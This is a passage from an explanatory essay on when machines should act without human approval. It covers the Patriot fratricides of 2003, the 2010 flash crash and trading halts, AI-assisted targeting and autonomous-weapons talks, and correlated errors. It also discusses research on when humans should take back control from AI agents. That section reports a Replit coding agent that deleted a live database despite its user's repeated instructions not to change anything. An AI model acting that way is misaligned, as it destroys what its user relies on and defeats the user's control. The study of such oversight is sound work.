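This comparison assumes that a person who has time responds to every real danger and ignores every false alarm. Real people sometimes get both wrong, and allowing for this strengthens the case for letting the machine act. If the person in the right-hand column also missed 10 percent of real dangers and reacted to 10 percent of false alarms, the loss from waiting would be 5.75. Waiting would still be better than acting, but by less. The comparison also assumes that the machine's action always prevents the harm when the alarm is right, which favours the machine.

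The better choice can change within seconds. With the same costs and a *p* of 0.6, the machine should wait while *q* is below 0.13 and act once *q* rises above that. As an aircraft approaches V1, the pilot becomes more likely to be too late, so *q* rises even if the alarm is no more reliable than before.

People still have to decide how bad each kind of error is. Treating a missed danger as five times as bad as a false action is a moral judgment, and an engineer who sets an alarm's threshold makes a judgment of this kind even without writing down any numbers. People also have to estimate *p*, and a good estimate for one place may be badly wrong for another.

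### When a human approver makes things worse

Supporters of limits set in advance also argue that a live approver who is in no position to refuse can be worse than none, because that person delays the machine without adding a real check. Even people who are free to refuse can make decisions less accurate, as the students in Douer and Meyer's study did when they overruled a good aid too often.

Requiring an operator's approval before the machine acts can be a poor compromise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator. The computer either waited for approval, gave the operator a limited time to veto its action, or acted and then informed the operator. According to Inagaki, the veto minimised the expected time to finish and acting before informing the operator gave the best result for mental workload, so approval was best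 on neither measure. But the simulation used computer models of operators, and neither measure covered whether a real operator would have caught a serious mistake.

A nominal approver can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that developers and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without explaining what the human does or whether it helps. They cite Green (2022), who warned that requiring human oversight of government algorithms lets agencies adopt flawed ones and avoid accountability for the harm.

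The law can encourage this. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a person to the process, even if that person contributes nothing. The UK's data-protection regulator insists human input in such decisions must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues say suppliers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

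The approver may suffer too, by taking the blame when a system they could barely control fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term moral crumple zone for such a person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an automated car that suddenly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. If the car crashes, people may blame the driver, even though the designers left the driver too little time to understand what was happening.

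These are strong arguments against nominal approval, but they don't show that a machine would be safe without an approver. An organisation could instead give the approver more time, better information or fewer cases to review. Limits set in advance can also hide responsibility if nobody records who chose them, because a company can then avoid accountability by blaming its software for following a bad rule, as it might otherwise blame its reviewer.

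Some users would rather not approve every action. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with simulated robots in virtual reality on a search-and-rescue and intelligence mission. Several said that human control was important, but not if it increased their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robots' activities. The sample was small, and soldiers may have different concerns from the civilians the robots would search for or observe.

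### Acting at machine speed in cyber-defence

Attackers can make delay more harmful by acting faster. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a website about national security, applies this argument to cyber-defence. A defence that waits for an analyst's decision runs at human speed, however much AI helps the analyst. If an adversary lets software find and exploit a weakness without human approval, the attack may finish before the defender's review does.

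The article cites the Zero Day Clock, which a group of security researchers uses to track the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers project that it will fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. AI tools have begun to write fixes for the vulnerabilities they find, but people usually review the fixes before installing them.

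The Cipher Brief article argues that a reviewer who redoes all the machine's work loses much of the benefit of using it, while one who doesn't check the work at all adds little protection. The article accepts that some reviewers catch real errors and should stay. It is also more cautious about lethal decisions such as AI-assisted targeting than about cyber-defence, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

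The figures support a narrower conclusion than the article's. An analyst can review one repair properly in a day, so at present the number of repairs is probably a bigger obstacle than the deadline for each. A one-minute deadline would rule out most reviews, but that figure is a projection. The argument is already convincing for attacks in progress, where software may be able to copy data or disable machines within seconds.

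Defenders can also give the machine more authority over some actions than others. Temporarily disconnecting an office laptop does little harm if the alarm is false, so it makes sense to let software do it without asking. Changing the code that runs a hospital's equipment could do far more harm, and an analyst may be unable to undo it. However, an attacker who works out the rules could set off false alarms to make the defence disconnect its own computers. The defender would then need to limit how many computers the software could disconnect before an analyst stepped in.

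### The Patriot incidents of 2003

People who set limits can't foresee every situation the machine will meet. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

Patriot crews were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles, and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

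A Patriot battery fired at a British Tornado fighter that was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado had begun to descend, and its flight path matched the battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them.

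The battery also sent the aircraft an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew didn't know about it. The crew on the ground had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry found several mistakes in decisions people had made beforehand. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have matched the known threat from Iraq more closely. The rules for self-defence did not do enough to protect friendly aircraft. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but paid too little attention to spotting false alarms. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) confirmed that the battery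 had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft.

The machine had permission to fire in this case. When the Ministry of Defence calls the battery "autonomous", it means that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They had time for more than one exchange with the machine, but little information with which to question its classification. The inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

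The case therefore counts against both limits set in advance and live approval, because the limits were too broad and the people who were supposed to catch the system's mistakes had learned to trust it. It also resembles Überlingen, where people had time to resolve the conflict but no good way to get the information they needed.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board's summary indicates that the system misidentified this aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which bombed a radar in response.

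The Defense Science Board blamed these incidents partly on Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure, which would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. With 60 batteries operating, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected occasionally.

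The earlier comparison shows why such a ratio matters. Suppose a system raises an alarm for 99 percent of missiles and 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, it raises about four false alarms for each correct one, so *p* is about 0.2. In an attack with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, *p* would be 0.999. Firing at once could therefore be right in the attack but wrong among thousands of friendly flights, even with the same machine and settings.

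Some of this was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Even when people have years to set limits, they can fail to act on what they already know.

### Narrowing and revising the limits

Supporters of advance limits can reply that people should correct bad limits rather than abandon them. The Royal Air Force's inquiry called for criteria that fitted the Iraqi threat more closely, and the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors through which aircraft could return. Both changes would help a crew or a machine without requiring more time at the moment of firing.

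However, the committee did not think better limits were enough. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support them. This recommendation makes sense for a battery whose crew has a minute to decide and can get a fuller air picture, but it would do much less for a crew facing many missiles at once.

An organisation can also revise its limits too late. The second fatal incident happened less than two weeks after the first. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might not have saved the second aircraft anyway, since the system seems to have misclassified it as something else. An organisation that changes its limits only after accidents will correct the mistake it has just seen but may miss a related one.

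Another option is to decide in advance when the machine should lose some of its authority. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, apply this idea to AI agents. Agents' mistakes may come in clusters, because an agent that misreads a file can base its next steps on the error. To represent this, they use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents for a while. With one type of incident, a simple version is

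*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α*e^(−*β*(*t* − *t*ₖ))

Here *λ*(*t*) is the expected rate at time *t*, *μ* is the normal rate, and *t*ₖ is the time of the *k*th incident. The sum covers every incident before *t*. Each incident adds *α* to the rate, and *β* sets how quickly that addition fades.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.01 mistakes a minute, and each mistake raises that rate by 0.04, an increase that halves every ten minutes. The first mistake raises the rate to 0.05. A second mistake ten minutes later raises it to 0.07, and after another ten minutes it is down to 0.04. If people had set a limit of 0.06, one mistake alone would not trigger a takeover. A person would take over after the second mistake and could return control once the rate had fallen.

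Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones, using records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks. Models that included past incidents predicted new ones better than similar models that didn't. The evidence is preliminary, partly because the coding records contained only 52 incidents for testing and their labels were provisional.

They also trained software to decide when control should pass between a person and an AI in simulated projects. Switching control this way scored better than leaving either one in control throughout, on a measure that balances results against costs and risk. Constant human control gave the steadiest results and the best final quality, but cost the most. They assumed in the simulations that human checks make mistakes less likely to spread, so the results aren't evidence that the checks do.

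This approach depends on the machine staying within its limits. Yan and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, even though its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Yan and colleagues regard restricting the agent's permissions and separating its workspace from important systems as the first line of defence. An agent without permission to delete a database can't do so, however badly it misinterprets its instructions.

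Limits that respond to recent mistakes also depend on someone noticing those mistakes promptly. Yan and colleagues assume in their model that the supervisor sees each incident in time. They acknowledge that if detection is slow, more incidents can build up before anyone takes over, and that continuous supervision may then be worth more. Engineers may therefore need to set tighter initial limits for an agent whose mistakes are hard to detect, even if it makes fewer of them.

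## The view that fast machine decisions should be slowed or withheld

An organisation that restricts an agent because nobody would notice its mistakes in time is already taking some decisions away from it. Some people would do this much more widely. They argue that when humans can't judge a decision in the time available, someone should either allow more time or keep the machine from making the decision.

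Their best point is that people often choose the time budget themselves. In the earlier braking example, the driver had 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h, but would have 4.0 seconds at 30 km/h. With the illustrative times used before, one round of warning and reply takes 3.6 seconds, so at the lower speed the driver and car could just about decide together. A town council can provide this extra time by lowering the speed limit, even if the sensors and the driver react no faster.

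The drawback is that every driver arrives later every day, to gain a few seconds that hardly anyone will need. Whether such a drawback is acceptable depends on the case, and in one case from financial markets it was very small.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down about 4 percent. They fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The rapid fall began in E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trade electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

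At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used a program set to target 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the resulting loop, in which the program's sales raised trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

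Other machines, run by high-frequency traders, strengthened the loop. These traders buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators called "hot-potato" trading. Sixteen such accounts made almost a third of all E-Mini trades that day but rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts between them.

A simple model with invented figures shows why this mattered. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. If the program sold *S* contracts in the last minute, it will sell

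0.09 × (10,000 + *mS*)

in the next. If *m* is 1, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If *m* is 5, they settle at about 1,640, and if *m* is 10, at 9,000. Once *m* exceeds about 11, they grow without limit. A 9 percent share is modest only as long as the volume comes from people who want to keep what they buy.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. According to extracts from the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net in that time, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

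At 2:45:28, a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not execute any. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. So the market could absorb the program's sales once buyers had come back.

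One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since prices might have recovered anyway. But the recovery began at the moment of the pause, and SEC and CFTC (2010) staff also dated it from the pause in slides they presented that May. The single large seller may not fully explain the fall. The regulators found no market manipulation in 2010, but US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating E-Mini prices, including on that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

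The five-second pause during the flash crash was hardly long enough for a person to take in what had happened, let alone discuss it with a machine. CME staff had written the rule beforehand, and software applied it without anyone approving the pause. The flash crash is therefore good evidence that slowing machines down can help, but not that it helps by giving people time to judge. It also shows that a delay can itself be a limit set in advance. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after a big news event.

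### Trading halts since 2010

Stop Logic covered the futures but not the shares of the companies in the index. Many shares kept falling after 2:45, and some briefly traded at a cent. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule for individual stocks that the SEC approved the month after the crash. If a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands outside which a stock can't trade.

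Rules that took effect in 2013 halt trading on all US exchanges when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 7 percent threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, call a client and reconsider.

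A halt can also make a fall in prices worse if traders see it coming and rush to sell before it begins. Chinese regulators gave this as a reason when they suspended their market-wide halt in January 2016, after four days in force. Its first threshold was a fall of only 5 percent, so the market reached it sooner.

Delaying trading in only part of a market may also hide a fall in prices from the rules meant to respond to it. On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand, and an SEC research note found that by 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the usual start, it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. People could already trade the same stocks elsewhere. Until about 9:42, the S&P 500 index stayed well above the prices of funds and futures that follow it, probably because it still included old prices for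 unopened stocks. The index fell by at most 5.2 percent that day, while the E-Mini fell by 7 percent. The market-wide halt depends on the index, so the delay at one exchange may have kept part of the fall from counting towards a halt.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

In war, people who want machines to slow down want time to avoid killing the wrong person. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that the system helped to generate and prioritise targets. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that US officials have confirmed using AI to assist air strikes in Iran. Hehir writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules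 on AI weapons.

The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. That is an average of about 42 an hour. If, for illustration, checking one target properly takes half an hour, 21 people have to be checking at any moment, which a large military could manage. Hehir also mentions a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in an hour, which would require 500 people. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, describes the 1,000 as targeting decisions, which need not all lead to a strike.

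How much human checking took place, and how well it worked, is still disputed. Officials say that AI makes strikes more precise. Critics reply that people can't verify targets as fast as software suggests them, and point to the bombing of a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 children and teachers. Hehir acknowledges that most accounts blame human error for the bombing, and does not claim that software chose the school. She argues that acting quickly on bad intelligence is dangerous whether a person or a machine produced it. After civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War said it could not determine whether the strikes had involved AI, which leaves outsiders unable to settle the argument about precision.

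Commanders create much of the time pressure in such a campaign. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, but a building will usually still be there tomorrow. Commanders could allow more time for each decision about a building by striking fewer buildings each day, though they would lose some surprise and momentum. The extra time would help only if someone used it to check whether the intelligence was still correct.

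On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed these problems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of human control among the commission's concerns. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told members that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The responsibility measure described earlier supports her point, since an operator who presses the button every time contributes nothing to the outcome.

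### Human control as a policy demand

Campaigners call for "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2026) applies the phrase to decisions about the use of force. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal approval, but people define it differently.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its president told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would also prohibit systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Hehir asks for a person who is clearly responsible for every targeting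 decision, legal review before deployment and strict limits on where, when and how a system may operate. The last two are limits set in advance, and those who would slow or withhold machine decisions disagree with supporters of such limits mainly about which decisions no limit could make acceptable.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses looser wording, requiring that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. This flexibility makes sense for a gun that defends a ship, but it leaves the Pentagon to judge whether its own oversight is good enough.

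The directive also concerns weapons, while software like Maven proposes targets for them. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A contract can also impose limits if both sides accept them. In February 2026, Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed with its competitor, OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

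Summers argues more specifically that people should keep some targeting decisions because no fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so engineers can't specify the right answer beforehand. In British practice, a policy adviser makes that judgement, while a legal adviser says whether the strike would be lawful. A lawful strike may still turn a neighbouring country against the alliance or make local people stop helping it. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements people will keep, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting.

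In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that a machine should never decide alone to open fire, because it can't infer what a figure in a window intends. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions.

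His example shows that human judgement fails too, so it can't establish that a machine would have done worse. Nobody has published a fair comparison of humans and machines in close combat. The example does show that someone answered for the mistake, since Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few civilians to confuse with the enemy.

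### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

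In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. That was not enough in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. Antena 3 says that Russia led the obstruction, and that diplomats thought the United States had looked for a compromise. Before the talks, the United States had proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

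Accounts of the French and German positions conflict. WGCU listed both countries among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 listed them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

States have overcome this obstacle before. In 1995 they agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, and when talks on landmines stalled, the countries that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the UN process. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty but gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A treaty might therefore influence the main military powers even if they don't join it, though landmines had probably become less important to them than AI is now.

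### Nuclear launch decisions

States come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. These are political statements, and nobody can verify that states comply with them. They cover the decision to launch but not necessarily the sensors and software that would alert a president to an attack.

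A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Officers must use part of that time to confirm the warning and reach the president before the decision can start. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond, a recollected figure that gives only an idea of the scale. A president could have many exchanges with a machine in six minutes but would not have nearly enough time to investigate whether its warning was true.

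A person can still catch a machine's error if they have an independent reason to doubt it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Other officers might not have done the same, but a system that launched automatically on its sensors' warning would have lacked even the chance of such a check.

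Governments can also act alone to give leaders more time to decide. A president has only minutes if the plan is to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate hours or days later. A country that relied on them could give up launching on warning and wait to see whether anything exploded before deciding. It would risk losing its land-based missiles, and it would need communications that survived the attack.

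A promise that a human will decide does not specify which human. In Practice Source's *UVA Law*, an interview about delegating the start of a war to machines, a University of Virginia law professor recalls that President Dwight Eisenhower delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons to seven military officials. The professor worries that this kind of delegation can weaken civilian command of the armed forces, a concern that applies to officers as well as software.

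### When the other side does not slow down

The most common objection to slowing down in war is that the enemy won't. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful against China, where the pace and scale of operations would be different. The objection has the same form as the cyber-defence argument described earlier. It is convincing when both sides are shooting at moving forces and the first to fire survives, but much weaker when the targets are a list of buildings. It also assumes that faster strikes bring victory closer, which Summers disputes for strikes that make a country lose its allies.

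Delay can also kill people directly. Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, on Ukraine, describes Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. If dozens of drones arrive at once and an operator has to approve every shot, some will get through and hit soldiers or civilians. Withholding the decision from the machine would not give people control over the outcome in this case, because they would decide too slowly.

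People who want to slow machines down can accept this exception without weakening their position much. Octopus attacks unmanned aircraft in flight, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken strike on a house. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar exception for supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against mass attacks. But the Patriot incidents show that a weapon operating under a rule meant for missile defense can still kill an aircrew.

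The Cipher Brief's other example, a Ukrainian AI system called Avengers, is harder for supporters of this view. Avengers analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Officials say people still validate the targets, and the system does not fire. According to the article, the volume of targets can undermine the conditions that make human safeguards meaningful, even when the safeguards formally remain in place.

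This is a reasonable fear, but the article gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a target or how often they reject one. The volume alone doesn't show that approval is nominal. Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, which would overwhelm a single analyst. But at two minutes each, they would take 400 hours, or ten people working 40 hours a week. At half an hour each, they would take 150 people. Whether approval is nominal depends on how many analysts there are and whether they have any information besides what the software shows them.

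Ukraine may not have the people to spare. The article reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and that one brigade said it had lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. An army this short of people gains a lot from every task it can give to a machine. But what a desperate defender chooses is a poor guide to what a much stronger attacker has to do. Even this article recommends keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions that allow time.

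### Who can impose a delay

A trading pause works because an exchange runs the only system on which its contracts trade. When CME stopped executing E-Mini orders, the fastest firm had to wait as long as the slowest, so no firm lost its place by waiting. Where the same shares trade in several places, a regulator with authority over all of them can impose a common halt, as US rules now do. A trader who pauses alone may sell later at a worse price.

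Road speed works in much the same way. A council's lower limit applies to everyone on the street. A careful driver can slow down without waiting for it, but can't slow the car behind.

No authority controls both sides of a war, but one side can slow some of its own decisions without the enemy's consent. An attacker can take more time when the target will stay where it is, and a nuclear power can stop planning to launch on warning. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot slow down, because the attacker determines how much time it has. The crew can gain a little time by detecting the missile sooner, but otherwise has to rely on limits set in advance.

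An agreement between enemies could let both sides safely slow more decisions. According to Antena 3, US officials said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva talks. Checking compliance would be difficult. Summers points out that governments can restrict a physical weapon more easily than a judgement inside a process. Inspectors could count launchers, but if two countries promised that a person would approve every strike, neither could see from outside whether the other's officers spent ten minutes on each approval or two seconds.

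## Whether small losses of control stay small

Supporters of the three views disagree on whether small losses of control spread and whether design can contain them. People can accept small losses in exchange for a machine's speed if those losses nearly always stay small, but if they tend to spread, even a useful machine may need a delay or a person's approval before it acts. A small loss can become large if it happens very often, affects many machines at once, or sets off other machines before anyone can step in.

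### Repetition

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance, each time it decides, of making a serious error that nobody corrects in time. If its decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such error in *n* decisions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for a single decision. A machine that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes 30,000 in 30 days, so the chance is about 95 percent, and the average is three errors. To keep the chance below 1 percent for a whole year, engineers would have to reduce *p* to about 1 in 36 million. They could hardly confirm this by testing, because they would need more than 100 million test decisions without an error to be 95 percent sure.

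Repetition makes a serious error almost certain, but not necessarily a large one. Whether errors accumulate depends on how long each lasts, because the average number in effect at once equals the number that occur per day multiplied by the number of days each lasts. At 0.1 errors a day, errors that people undo within half a day rarely overlap. If nobody notices them for 100 days, an average of ten are in effect at once. For the defence software in the earlier example, that would mean ten hospital computers offline at once instead of one for a few hours.

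### Common error

The 95 percent figure assumes that errors are independent. This assumption can fail for copies of the same program, because an input that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in the rest. In the extreme case, 1,000 copies each make one decision a day and are always right or wrong together. They still make three errors in 30 days on average, but the chance of any error in that time falls from 95 percent to 0.3 percent because errors come 1,000 at a time.

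This makes the danger hard to see beforehand. An organisation would have an 83 percent chance of running these copies for five years without an error, and could easily conclude that they were safe.

Real programs usually fall between the two extremes, but some come close to the second. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Although no machine had misjudged an urgent situation, the case is a fair warning about defence software that acts by itself, because a bad rule could reach every customer just as quickly.

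Errors with a shared cause also weaken backups. If two independent checks each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions, both miss 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that makes the other check miss too, both miss about 1 in 900. An organisation that uses one copy of a model to check another should therefore not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will miss.

### Interaction in markets

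Machines can also make each other's errors worse, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Smaller, faster jumps happen in single stocks. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted these jumps in 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years. They included a jump if the price moved more than 0.8 percent in one direction, over more than ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021.

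That rise is partly due to a single day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 of the events, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969. Henrichs and colleagues attribute the increase that week to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet against a stock rush to buy it back.

Researchers disagree about how much machines contribute to mini flash crashes by reacting to one another. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an earlier suggestion that several trading algorithms might be reacting to one another, but attributes the crashes to market regulation. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) lists feedback loops as one of five explanations. Another is human error, which the SEC considered the cause of most cases.

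A price can also jump without a chain reaction. Suppose sellers are offering 100 shares at $50.00 and the next offers are at $50.50. A single order for 200 shares moves the price by 1 percent, whoever sent it. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that one order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of the events they studied. Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened before the events, and that the biggest jumps tended to involve few shares. They think that brief shortages of offers explain more than machines reacting to one another, although they lacked complete records of the offers and don't rule out other causes.

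These brief price jumps are therefore weak evidence that interacting machines run out of control, but better evidence that people can do little once a price starts to move. Prices also do not always return to their earlier level. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the jumps had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40 percent had recovered completely within 100 trades.

Investigators may struggle to find a cause even when they have the traders' own records. US Treasury bond prices swung sharply on 15 October 2014. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, the official report found no single clear cause but stressed how strongly human and algorithmic traders depended on one another.

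### Accidental escalation

People worry that two automated military systems could start a fight that neither government wanted. A ship's defence system might lock its radar onto an approaching drone as a precaution. The drone's software could treat this as preparation for an attack and jam the radar, and the ship's system could treat the jamming as an attack.

A simple model shows when such a fight escalates. Suppose side A responds to each hostile act with one *a* times as strong, and side B responds with one *b* times as strong. Each round then multiplies the strength by *ab*. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.8, *ab* is 1.2, so the fight escalates even though B always does less than A has just done. After ten rounds it is about six times as intense. If B reduces *b* to 0.6, *ab* falls to 0.9 and the fight dies down.

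One side can therefore stop the escalation through restraint, provided it knows roughly how the other will respond. The speed of the exchanges determines how far the fight escalates before anyone can try this. If each exchange takes two seconds and officers need a minute to understand what is happening, 30 exchanges will pass in that time. If each one multiplies the intensity by 1.2, the fight would then be more than 200 times as intense as at the start, though real weapons would run out long before that.

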